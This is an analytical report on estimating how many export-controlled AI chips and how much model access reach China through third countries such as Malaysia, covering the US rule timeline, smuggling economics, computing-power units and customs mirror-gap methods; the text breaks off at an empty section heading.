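# Estimating how much restricted AI hardware and model access leaks through third countries

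## The controls, the routes around them and what is counted

In export control, diversion means moving a controlled item, or the use of it, from a place where people may lawfully have it to a place where they may not. This report covers the diversion of the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of access to the leading models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has usually refused one. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia. Buyers in many other countries could still order them, and some passed the chips on to China or let Chinese customers use them remotely.

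A permissive jurisdiction is a country or territory where a buyer could lawfully obtain the chip or model at the time in question. A restricted jurisdiction is one to which nobody may supply it without special permission. China is by far the most important restricted jurisdiction, and US chip rules treat Hong Kong and Macau much like the mainland.

No agency publishes a count of what passes from one group to the other. Estimators infer it from customs statistics, the size of data centres, court cases and grey-market prices, and their ranges are wide. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million units of computing power smuggled into China through 2025. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about undetected smuggling. Published figures also differ because estimators counted different things, under rules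 that changed several times while they were counting.

### How a server reaches a barred buyer

An AI chip passes through several companies before it is used. Nvidia designs its chips and contracts out their manufacture, mostly to TSMC in Taiwan. The finished chips then go into servers, which typically hold eight of them plus ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips mostly ship in racks of 72. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that these brought in only about 20% of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI attributes the rest to chips that firms such as Dell and Supermicro built into their own servers.

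The server maker sells to a distributor, or directly to a cloud company, a university or a telecoms operator. Each seller knows its own customer, but after two or three sales, nobody upstream may know where the machine is. In the largest criminal case so far, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of steering $2.5 billion of servers to a company that could not have stored or used them all, and say that brokers sent most of them on to China. Checks do not always prevent diversion. Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation of one $120 million order because it was so large, but Epoch AI still lists the order as a diversion.

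The trade exists because the controls raise the price of chips in China. A dealer in Singapore could order an H100, the Nvidia chip that became the industry standard in 2023, at the going price, but a company in Shenzhen could not, so buyers there competed for whatever chips got through. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. Two cases in its list for which both prices are available fall outside that range. Chips worth about $50 million from the maker sold for $103 million, or 2.1 times as much, and $180 million of chips sold for $230 million, or 1.3 times as much.

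A little arithmetic shows how much room such prices leave. Let P be the maker's price of a chip, k the resale multiple, c the cost per chip of shell companies, brokers and freight, and s the chance of losing the chip on the way. Diversion pays when

(1 − s) × k × P > P + c

If c is small, a smuggler selling at 1.5 times the maker's price can lose one chip in three and still break even, and one selling at twice the price can lose one in two. Border seizures alone would have to be very frequent to make the trade unprofitable, though the formula leaves out the threat of prison.

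The risk ends once the goods are in China, because Chinese law does not forbid selling them. The premium is also a poor gauge of how much gets through. It may rise because fewer chips are arriving or because more buyers want them, and it may fall because of lawful supply. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand appeared to drop in mid-2025, when the US government again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip.

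### Re-export, rental and model access

Capacity can leak in three ways, and the law treats them differently.

Re-export means sending goods on from the country that first imported them. The server itself crosses the border, perhaps under a false description or through another country. The United States claims authority over the chip wherever it goes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, regulates shipments from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers inside them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made chip under BIS authority remains so after a foreign company builds it into a server. A chip fabricated in Taiwan and assembled into a server in Malaysia therefore still needs US permission to go on to Shanghai, though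 the shipment often does not break Malaysian law.

Renting gives a customer access to hardware without moving it. A cloud company in Johor or Jakarta buys the servers lawfully, and a customer in Beijing logs in. Export lawyers call this remote access, and it was generally lawful for most of the period under study. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes companies from restricted countries renting capacity in Southeast Asia while the rules covered physical supply to them. Since November 2023 a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary has needed a licence to take delivery of an H100, but it could rent the same chip from a Malaysian cloud company. That changed in November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for chips going to data centres that serve such customers on a large scale.

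BIS now takes a harsher view of the earlier rentals too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS accompanied the new rule with assertions about the legal status of past deployments, which the law firm calls contestable. An estimator can hardly settle that dispute, so it is more practical to list rented capacity in a separate column, with the date, and let readers decide whether to count it as a violation.

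Users reach a hosted model on its provider's computers through an app or a programming interface, so they receive neither hardware nor the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Access is restricted mainly by providers' own terms of service, some of which exclude China. The US government wrote a control on the export of model weights in January 2025, but it never enforced the rule and has now removed it. Even if enforced, the rule would have had little effect on hosted access, because the weights stay with the provider. Someone who uses a hosted model from a place where its provider does not offer it has usually broken a contract but no export law.

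These differences are easy to miss when people cite the figures. A Malaysian company that bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 and rented them to a firm in Beijing broke no US rule, on the usual reading, but selling them to the firm would have been an offence. Either way, the Beijing firm would have had the use of 1,000 H100s. A study of how well the law is working should count only the sale, while a study of how much computing power China has should count both. Epoch AI's total for smuggled chips leaves out capacity rented abroad, so an estimate of rentals would complement it.

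### The rules by date

Whether a given shipment was diversion depends on the day it moved. The main changes were these.

- 7 October 2022. BIS released the first broad controls on advanced AI chips, aimed mainly at China and Macau. The date stands in the official text of the following year's rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia soon brought out the A800 and H800, versions that complied with the limits, and sold them in China until October 2023.

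- 17 October 2023. BIS announced tighter limits, which put an end to the A800 and H800, and published them in the Federal Register on 25 October. It had seen Chinese companies use third countries to get round the first rule, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), and so it extended the licence requirement to other places, among them Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). From 17 November a supplier also needed a licence to sell to a company with its headquarters in China, wherever the company took delivery. Some exporters later doubted that this part had survived, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that it had.

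- 9 April 2025. The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed for China under the 2023 limits. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed both dates in a filing to US securities regulators.

- 13 May 2025. BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January. The announcement, which stands in BIS's *News and Updates*, came two days before companies would have had to comply.

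- July and August 2025. Many accounts, Epoch AI's among them, say that Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July. More exactly, it gave an assurance in July that licences would come and began to issue them in August, as Share Price Target's *US licenses Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) to export chips to China* reported. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* likewise speaks of the approval of H20 sales. The requirement itself stayed. China then restricted imports of the H20 from its own side.

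- 14 July 2025. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips needed a permit, with immediate effect. The official text is MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025).

- 13 January 2026. BIS announced that it would consider licences for China case by case for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The text appeared two days later as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Among the conditions in the Federal Register version, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States.

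- 10 July 2026. BIS eased the rules for the UAE and allowed its government and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence.

- 19 November 2026. BIS published a rule that formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS confirms the date and the withdrawal on its own site.

Malaysia's permit requirement is narrower than the ministry's announcement suggests. It rests on a clause of the Strategic Trade Act that applies when an exporter knows or suspects that goods will be used for a "restricted activity", which the Act defines by reference to weapons of mass destruction. According to *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, a trader who expects the chips to end up in an ordinary Chinese data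 centre does not, on a plain reading, have to give notice, though the ministry may still insist on it in every case. Where the duty applies, a company that knowingly ignores it faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. A re-export from Malaysia to China in late 2025 could therefore be a serious offence under American law but, quite possibly, no offence under Malaysian law.

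An H200 licence permits an export but does not confirm delivery. Between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS approved 879,868 chips for China out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and cited in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Several of the large orders in those records were still listed as "not shipped". In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026), and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Counting all 879,868 as lawful Chinese imports would therefore overstate China's legal supply by hundreds of thousands of chips, and an estimate that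 subtracts legal supply from China's total would understate smuggling by the same number.

The rule of 19 November 2026 matters most for work on third countries, because the five countries it names had been permissive jurisdictions throughout. The BIS (2026) announcement mentions only data centres in third countries, without naming the five. They are named in the licensing section of the rule, which Morrison Foerster, A&O Shearman and National Law Review all summarise in the same way. BIS will judge applications case by case, weighing how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the agency. Buyers with a US parent company need no licence if the exporter reports the recipients, items, quantities and performance each month. Goods already in transit on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old terms, so some of the chips that Malaysian customs record in December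 2026 will have needed no licence.

The position for an H100 or H200, leaving out smaller exceptions, comes to this:

| Buyer | October 2022 to November 2023 | November 2023 to November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in China | Licence, usually refused | Licence, usually refused; case by case from January 2026 | Licence, case by case |
| Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere | No general requirement | Licence | Licence |
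| Company in Saudi Arabia or the UAE | No general requirement | Licence; approved UAE buyers exempt from July 2026 | Licence, approval presumed; approved UAE buyers exempt |
| Local company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | No licence | No licence in practice | Licence, case by case |
| US-owned company in those five countries | No licence | No licence in practice | No licence; monthly reports |

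The words "in practice" cover the months when the AI Diffusion Rule was formally in place but not enforced. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) is the source for the exemption for approved UAE buyers after November.

### What an estimate can measure

In an invented example, a permissive country imports 150,000 H100s and 50,000 B200s in a year, and 20,000 of the B200s go on to China. The B200 is a Blackwell chip with about two and a half times the H100's peak speed. The amount leaked can be measured in at least seven ways. In the formulas, n is the number of diverted chips of one model, p is the price of that model, w is its speed relative to an H100, and Σ means adding up over all models.

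| Target | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | N = Σ n | 20,000 |
| Dollars | V = Σ (p × n) | $740 million at $37,000 a chip |
| H100-equivalents (H100e) | C = Σ (w × n) | 50,000 |
| Yearly flow | F = C for one year | 50,000 H100e a year |
| Accumulated stock | S = last year's S + F − chips retired | 75,000 H100e, if 30,000 had come earlier and 5,000 of those have worn out |
| Leakage rate | L = F ÷ M, where M is the country's imports | 50,000 ÷ 275,000 = 18% |
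| Net gain | G = F − A, where A is what the buyer would have obtained anyway | 30,000 H100e, if A is 20,000 |

Customs records and indictments naturally use dollars, but dollar figures are the easiest to misread. A figure may use the maker's price or the Chinese grey-market price. At a resale multiple of 1.5 to 2, $1 billion of chips at Chinese prices is worth $500 million to $670 million at the maker's price. A figure may also cover bare chips or whole servers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone, so dividing the server's price by the price of one chip overstates the number of chips by about 38%.

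The leakage rate also depends on the unit. In the example, 10% of the country's imported chips leaked, but 18% of its imported computing power did, because smugglers chose the faster model. They have reason to, since freight and the risk of arrest rise far more with the number of boxes than with the speed of the chips inside.

The denominator of the leakage rate must also cover the same kind of goods as the numerator. A country's imports of all electronics are too broad a measure, and its imports from the United States alone are too narrow if the servers came from Taiwan. The rate is easier to calculate for a single company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's inspections found equipment equal to about 86,000 of them, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. If the missing 50,000 or so all went to China, the leakage rate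 would be 37%. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

A change in the rules shows up first in the yearly flow of smuggled chips, while the accumulated stock is what Chinese developers have to work with. The stock keeps growing after a successful crackdown unless the flow falls below the rate at which old chips wear out. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's chips last roughly three to six years, so few of those smuggled since 2023 will have worn out yet, and for now the running total of past flows is a fair stand-in for the stock. The medians for separate years do not generally add up to the median for the total, though. Epoch AI's medians of 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025 sum to 639,000, while its median for the two years together is 663,000. Because the ranges are lopsided, an estimate of the total has to combine the full ranges instead of adding the medians.

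Estimates of rented capacity must include the length of the rental, because the same machines may serve another customer the month after it ends. A customer who rents 10,000 H100e for three months gets 2,500 H100e-years. Adding owned and rented chips together requires converting both to H100e-years, which for owned chips means assuming how long the owner will keep them running.

Net gain matters most for judging the controls, but nobody can observe it. A Chinese company that could not get smuggled H100s might have bought H20s while they were on sale, Huawei chips, or time on servers in Malaysia. The capacity it would have obtained this way, A, is subtracted from the gross figure. Estimating A requires judging what would have happened without the smuggling. In 2024 Chinese buyers had several lawful alternatives, which suggests a larger A. In mid-2025, with H20 sales halted, they had fewer,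 and a smuggled chip probably added nearly its full capacity. Published totals, including Epoch AI's, are gross, so treating them as the damage done to the policy assumes that A is zero.

### Converting between units

The H100e, the usual common measure, is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI uses the "dense" speed, which leaves out a faster rating that applies only when a chip can skip zeros. Nvidia rates the older A100 at 624 trillion such operations a second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so an A100 is worth 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.315 H100e. One case in Epoch AI's table involves 400 A100s:

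400 × 0.315 = 126 H100e

Mixed shipments need one more guess. For the Supermicro case the table has about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, and about 141,000 H100e. If the other half were H100s or H200s, which count as one each, the figures imply a weight of about 2.53 for the B200:

(40,000 × 2.53) + (40,000 × 1) ≈ 141,000 H100e

The same weight reproduces the table's entry for Megaspeed, where 50,000 chips, 80% of them B200s, come to 111,000 H100e. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumed mix of chips is less certain. The 80,000 Supermicro chips would be worth about 117,000 H100e if 30% were B200s, instead of the assumed half, and about 165,000 if 70% were.

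The figure of 80,000 chips also rests on a guess about price, because the indictment's headline figure is in dollars. Dividing $2.5 billion by 80,000 gives about $31,000 per chip, close to the price of the chips alone. According to Epoch AI's own notes on prices, complete H100 servers cost around $35,000 per chip and complete Blackwell racks $44,000 to $49,000. At an average of $40,000 per chip, the $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 chips, or some 110,000 H100e, which is about a fifth less.

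US export rules use a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The November 2026 rule on data centres sets its limit at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). One H100e is therefore about 16,000 TPP, so an estimator can convert TPP figures in licence data to H100e by dividing them by 16,000.

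Comparing Epoch AI's prices with these weights shows how much measures in dollars and in computing power can diverge. The H20's weight follows from Epoch AI's statement that China bought almost $18 billion of the chips, amounting to around 220,000 H100e.

| Chip | Maker's price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (2025) | $10,000–13,000 | 0.15 | $67,000–87,000 |
| A100 (2022–23) | $10,000–15,000 | 0.32 | $32,000–48,000 |
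| H100 or H200 (2025) | $22,000–30,000 | 1 | $22,000–30,000 |
| B200, in racks | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | $13,000–17,000 |

A billion dollars' worth of H20s is 12,000 to 15,000 H100e, while the same value of B200s is 60,000 to 76,000. A news report that "$1 billion of AI chips" reached China therefore gives little indication of how much computing power arrived unless the chip model is known.

The H20's price points to a flaw in the H100e. Chinese companies paid three times as much per unit of peak speed for H20s as buyers elsewhere paid for H100s. Part of the reason must be that they could not buy the better chip, but peak speed is also a poor guide to inference, the running of a trained model to answer users. A model generates its answer a piece at a time and must read much of its weights for each piece, so its speed often depends on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory (its memory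 bandwidth), not on how fast it can calculate. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory. The US government evidently considered this in April 2025, when it imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips.

The gap is wide among the newest chips. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300, the later and larger-memory version of the Blackwell chip, has about eight times an H200's capacity for inference, but its peak 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times as high. A smuggled shipment of 8,000 H200s therefore has eight times as many chips as one of 1,000 GB300s and is a little over three times as large in H100e (8,000 against 2,500), but the two are about equally useful to a company that wants to serve a chatbot to the public.

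Blackwell chips made up a growing share of smuggled goods in 2025, roughly half by Epoch AI's estimate, so a series in H100e will understate how fast China's capacity to run models grew. The series is a better guide to training capacity, which depends more on raw arithmetic. Some studies publish only a total in H100e, from which readers can't work out the number of each chip. A count by chip model, with the month and price basis, can be converted into any of these units later.

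## Comparing customs records on the two sides of a border

When goods cross a border lawfully, one country's customs service normally records an export and the other's records an import. Economists call the difference between the two countries' totals a mirror gap. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

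Epoch AI describes this as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The two sets of records differ by $3.2 billion, so that reading leaves very little room for ordinary discrepancies. Customs records can differ by a lot without any smuggling, and most of the work in this method is finding out how much.

### Missing imports between Hong Kong and China

Economists developed the method to study tax evasion. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, wanted to know how much more Chinese importers cheated when the tax on a product was higher. Evasion itself leaves no record, so they compared, product by product, what Hong Kong reported selling to China in 1998 with what China reported buying from Hong Kong. A Hong Kong exporter had little to gain from a false declaration, but a Chinese importer who understated a shipment saved both the tariff and the value-added tax.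 For each product they calculated

gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China)

and measured how the gap changed with the tax rate. Each extra percentage point of tax went with about 3% more evasion. If that held over the whole range, the ratio of Hong Kong's exports to China's imports would be about 1.8 times as high for goods taxed at 40% as for goods taxed at 20%.

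Fisman and Wei kept only 1,663 of 5,113 products, after dropping those with missing records, mixed tax rates or almost no direct exports from Hong Kong. Even then the average gap was negative, meaning that China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded in direct exports to China. This was probably because Hong Kong re-exported more than five times as much in foreign goods as it exported directly, and Chinese customs apparently recorded some of those goods as coming from Hong Kong. Taiwan's government did not allow its firms to trade directly with the mainland at the time, so Taiwanese exporters often wrote Hong Kong on the label as the destination.

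The main result held because there was no reason for errors of this kind to vary with the tax rate. They shifted the average gap for all products but didn't change the relationship between the gap and the tax rate. Anyone who had looked only at the average would have concluded that there was no evasion. The size of a single gap is therefore weak evidence, and a pattern across many products, some with a motive for cheating and some without, is much stronger.

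Fisman and Wei also found evidence of how importers cheated. A product's gap tended to be smaller when similar products carried higher taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes. In 1996, the average gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items in a group of similar furniture than for the least taxed. After China introduced uniform tax rates for furniture in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3%.

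With AI chips, the main motive to hide a shipment shifts from the importer to the exporter. An exporter in Malaysia has much more to hide than the importer in China, so the entries that go missing are exports. There is also no tax rate to compare across products, so the comparison has to rely on whether each customs code covers controlled hardware.

### Choosing codes and lining up the records

Customs services worldwide classify goods under the Harmonized System, a shared set of six-digit product codes to which each country may add its own digits. No six-digit code is reserved for AI chips, and the hardware can plausibly fall under several. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives the codes Nvidia uses, and *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade data publisher OEC, uses two others as proxies.

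| Code | Why an estimator might use it | What else is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Nvidia's code for its complete AI servers | Ordinary servers and other processing units |
| 8471.80 | OEC's proxy for servers | Assorted computer units |
| 8473.30 | Nvidia's code for accelerator cards | Motherboards, cases, other computer parts |
| 8542.31 | OEC's proxy for AI chips | Processors for all kinds of devices |

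The last code is nearly useless because world imports under it came to $304 billion in 2023, according to OEC, and a few billion dollars of diverted chips would be too small to notice in that total. Heading 8471 as a whole is also too broad, since it includes laptops and tablets. A finer classification exists for some countries. Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to sort the ten-digit codes in US trade data by whether the goods go into AI infrastructure. Malaysia and China do not share codes at that level, so a comparison between them has to stop at six digits, as Fisman and Wei's did. It is best to calculate the gap for each code separately, and then for all of them together.

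The United Nations collects both countries' figures in its Comtrade database, which Fisman and Wei used for trade flows. The two series need four adjustments before one can be subtracted from the other.

Shipping time can make the two records differ, since a server that leaves Penang in late December may enter the Chinese figures in January. Over two years this affects only shipments near the start and end of the period, and it could widen the Malaysian gap only through goods that left before 1 January 2024 and arrived on or after that date. Chinese imports averaged about $160 million a month in the period, so a lag of a month or so cannot explain a gap of $3.2 billion. The estimator should also convert currencies month by month, because a single exchange rate for two years can shift the total by several per cent.

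Customs records usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports. Servers are expensive for their weight, so the correction is small. Even if freight and insurance added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion.

Re-exports cause more trouble because some countries report them separately from exports of their own products and others combine the two. An estimator who downloads only domestic exports will create a false gap between the two sides' records. In Fisman and Wei's data, China's recorded imports from Hong Kong were within 20% of Hong Kong's direct exports but differed about sixfold from its indirect exports. Chips that reach China through Malaysia are mostly foreign goods, so the Malaysian series must include re-exports.

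The gap then needs a baseline. Suppose that for ordinary electronics on the same route China records r times as much as Malaysia does. If M is China's figure for servers and X is Malaysia's, the excess E is

E = M − r × X

With M at $3.8 billion and X at $0.6 billion, an r of 1.1 leaves $3.1 billion and an r of 2 leaves $2.6 billion. The remainder would fall to zero only if r reached 6.3. The comparison goods should travel the way servers do, by air and through the same airport zones. Palm oil and rubber gloves reach China by other means, so their records will match better or worse for unrelated reasons.

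A second baseline is trade under the same codes on routes where nobody needs to hide a server, such as from Malaysia to Japan or the United States. If American customs also recorded six times what Malaysia did, the fault would lie in Malaysia's statistics. If Malaysia's records matched America's but not China's, the cause must be something specific to the Chinese trade.

### Why China's figure may be the honest one

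The inference depends on the importer declaring the goods truthfully. Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips, so a Chinese importer does not incriminate itself at home by declaring a rack of Blackwell chips as a server. It also gets customs papers that let it resell the machine openly and record it in its accounts. A false description would save little money, because China charges no ordinary tariff on computers or their parts and applies the same rate of value-added tax to both.

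Chinese institutions name restricted chips in public documents. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, lists a contract in which an institute under the industry ministry bought four A100s. The A100 has needed a US licence since October 2022. Shanghai Maritime University published a tender for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to help control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS found that such purchases were often part of large orders covering many products, though the buyers had not disguised the chips.

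This argument is weaker for the second half of 2025. By then China had restricted imports of the H20, and officials were urging companies to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites reports that the authorities often overlook grey imports, but an importer might still have preferred to describe the goods more vaguely to customs. If so, the Chinese total is too low and the gap understates how much hardware moved.

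Exporters in Malaysia had reason to conceal shipments more because of American law than local law, at least before Malaysia's permit requirement of July 2025. Companies buy and sell records of individual shipments from several countries, so a truthful export declaration naming a buyer in Shenzhen could reach American investigators. Exporters who were careless or unaware of the US rule had no reason to hide their shipments before that July, and those shipments are presumably included in Malaysia's $0.6 billion.

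### Transit, origin and ordinary servers

Countries commonly leave goods that pass through them out of their trade statistics, and they may also leave out goods that enter and leave an airport free zone without reaching the local market. If Taiwanese servers stop in Kuala Lumpur on their way to Shanghai, Malaysia may record nothing, and a gap could appear between Taiwan's and Malaysia's records without any smuggling.

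For that to happen, though, Chinese customs must also record the servers as coming from Malaysia. China is supposed to attribute goods to the country that made them, which here is Taiwan, but Fisman and Wei found that it sometimes uses the last port instead. Each invented case in this table follows a consignment of servers made in Taiwan and worth $100 million. The last column shows China's recorded imports from Taiwan and Malaysia combined, minus their combined recorded exports to China.

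| What happens | Taiwan records | Malaysia records | China records | Malaysia–China gap | Gap for both partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to China, passes through Malaysia | Export to China | Nothing | Import from Malaysia | $100m | 0 |
| Same, but China enters the origin | Export to China | Nothing | Import from Taiwan | 0 | 0 |
| Sold to a Malaysian buyer, who sends it on undeclared | Export to Malaysia | Import only | Import from Malaysia | $100m | $100m |
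| Same, but China enters the origin | Export to Malaysia | Import only | Import from Taiwan | 0 | $100m |
| Sold to a Malaysian buyer, who declares the onward shipment | Export to Malaysia | Import and export | Import from Malaysia | 0 | 0 |

Adding the partners together removes the innocent transit in the first row and keeps the diversion in the third. It also recovers the case in the fourth, which comparing only Malaysia and China would miss. The sum should also include Hong Kong, Singapore and any other likely transit point. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a buyer in Malaysia. That rack could belong in the third or the fourth row, and whether it is part of the $3.2 billion depends on what the exporter declared and which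 country the Chinese importer listed.

Transit shipments can also involve diversion. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the shipping papers described them as "computer components". A customs official said that the exporters had listed Malaysia as a transit point to get round restrictions. Another 30 servers were found in the airport's free zone in October, under a similar description, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Malaysian statistics could leave out such goods for routine reasons even when the goods are being diverted.

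The remaining explanation is that the servers held no AI chips. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has assembled server racks in Johor, Malaysia, since 2023, and Supermicro's new plant there began shipping at the end of 2024, with capacity for 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). Some of that output presumably goes to China. But a factory selling ordinary servers has no reason to hide its exports, so these sales should appear in both countries' figures. Ordinary servers can therefore account for much of China's $3.8 billion and still explain little of the gap, unless Malaysian statistics systematically leave out factories of this kind. The comparison with exports to America would show whether they do.

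Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, so servers with H20s could have travelled there lawfully in the first 15 months of the period. Honest exporters would have declared these servers too, but any that went through Malaysia as transit goods would widen the gap even though they were not diverted.

Price is the best way to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. The 30 servers seized in October were worth $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each. In a US case against the owner of Earthmade Computer, prosecutors allege that 27 servers worth $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each, went to Kuala Lumpur and on to a Chinese buyer (Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes the indictment). An ordinary server costs a few thousand dollars, or a few tens of thousands. Customs records often give quantity as well as value, so the average price can be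 calculated. China's $3.8 billion would be about 13,000 machines at $290,000 each, or about 250,000 at $15,000 each. If one country records weight and the other records the number of machines, value per kilogram from the Chinese records alone can be used instead.

### Diversion that leaves no gap

A mirror gap appears only when one side records a shipment correctly and the other does not, so several kinds of diversion don't produce one.

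The most obvious shipment that this comparison misses is one that both sides misdescribe. The seized servers in Kuala Lumpur were "components" on paper, and if the Chinese importer had used the same word, neither country's server figures would have included them. If the importer had written "server", the gap in the server code would have grown by the shipment's full value, and the parts code would have shown a gap in the opposite direction. Adding the codes together therefore cancels out the kind of mislabelling that Fisman and Wei found to be most common among importers. Both figures are worth publishing, because the server-only gap includes mislabelled goods, while the total across related codes shows what left Malaysia without any declaration.

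Some diversion may appear correctly in both countries' customs records. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, a New York Times investigation carried by the Indian Express, draws on thousands of shipment records and corporate documents. It cites trade records, mostly from Malaysia and Indonesia, that show a Malaysian electronics manufacturer sending high-priced servers with no brand label to a company in China that supplies universities and state-owned firms. If those servers contained restricted chips, they were diverted, but they may well be part of the $0.6 billion that Malaysia did record. The gap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on diversion along this route.

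Goods shipped through Hong Kong need a separate calculation because Hong Kong keeps its own customs statistics. Chips carried in a traveller's suitcase leave no customs record on either side. Renting chips abroad leaves none either, because the chips never cross the border. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers carried hard drives of data to Malaysia in March 2025 to train models on Nvidia chips there.

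### From the gap to computing power

Converting the $3.2 billion into H100e requires a price per H100e, which can be calculated from Epoch AI's list of known cases. The Megaspeed case involved $1.7 billion of hardware for 111,000 H100e, or about $15,000 each. The Supermicro case works out to about $18,000, and two cases involving H100s work out to $25,000. The lower prices are for shipments with many Blackwell chips, which give more speed per dollar.

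$3.2 billion ÷ $25,000 = 128,000 H100e

$3.2 billion ÷ $15,000 ≈ 213,000 H100e

That would be between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. If ordinary servers make up a third of the gap's value, $2.1 billion remains, and the range falls to 85,000 to 142,000.

Ordinary servers can make up a third of the machines in a shipment but far less than a third of its value. If an AI server is worth $290,000 and an ordinary one $15,000, a shipment of two AI servers and one ordinary server is worth $595,000. The ordinary server accounts for 2.5% of that, so removing it hardly changes the estimate.

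| Assumption | Value left | H100e at $25,000 | H100e at $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI servers | $3.2bn | 128,000 | 213,000 |
| A third of the machines are ordinary | $3.1bn | 125,000 | 208,000 |
| A third of the value is ordinary | $2.1bn | 85,000 | 142,000 |
| All AI servers, declared at 1.5 times the maker's price | $2.1bn | 85,000 | 142,000 |
| A third of the value is ordinary, and the rest declared at 1.5 times the maker's price | $1.4bn | 57,000 | 95,000 |

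The last two rows adjust for the smuggler's premium, which a Chinese importer may include in the value it declares. The prices of $15,000 and $25,000 are makers' prices, so they exclude it. If the importer paid 1.5 times the maker's price, the adjustment has the same effect as removing a third of the value.

Even the top row is probably too high for 2024, when most smuggled chips were H100s and H200s. The customs figures cover complete servers, and at a server price of $35,000 per chip, the whole $3.2 billion would be about 91,000 H100e. A careful estimate would split the gap by year, using about $35,000 for 2024 and about $20,000 for the Blackwell share of 2025. This split would change the result more than refining the freight allowance further.

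### Records of single shipments

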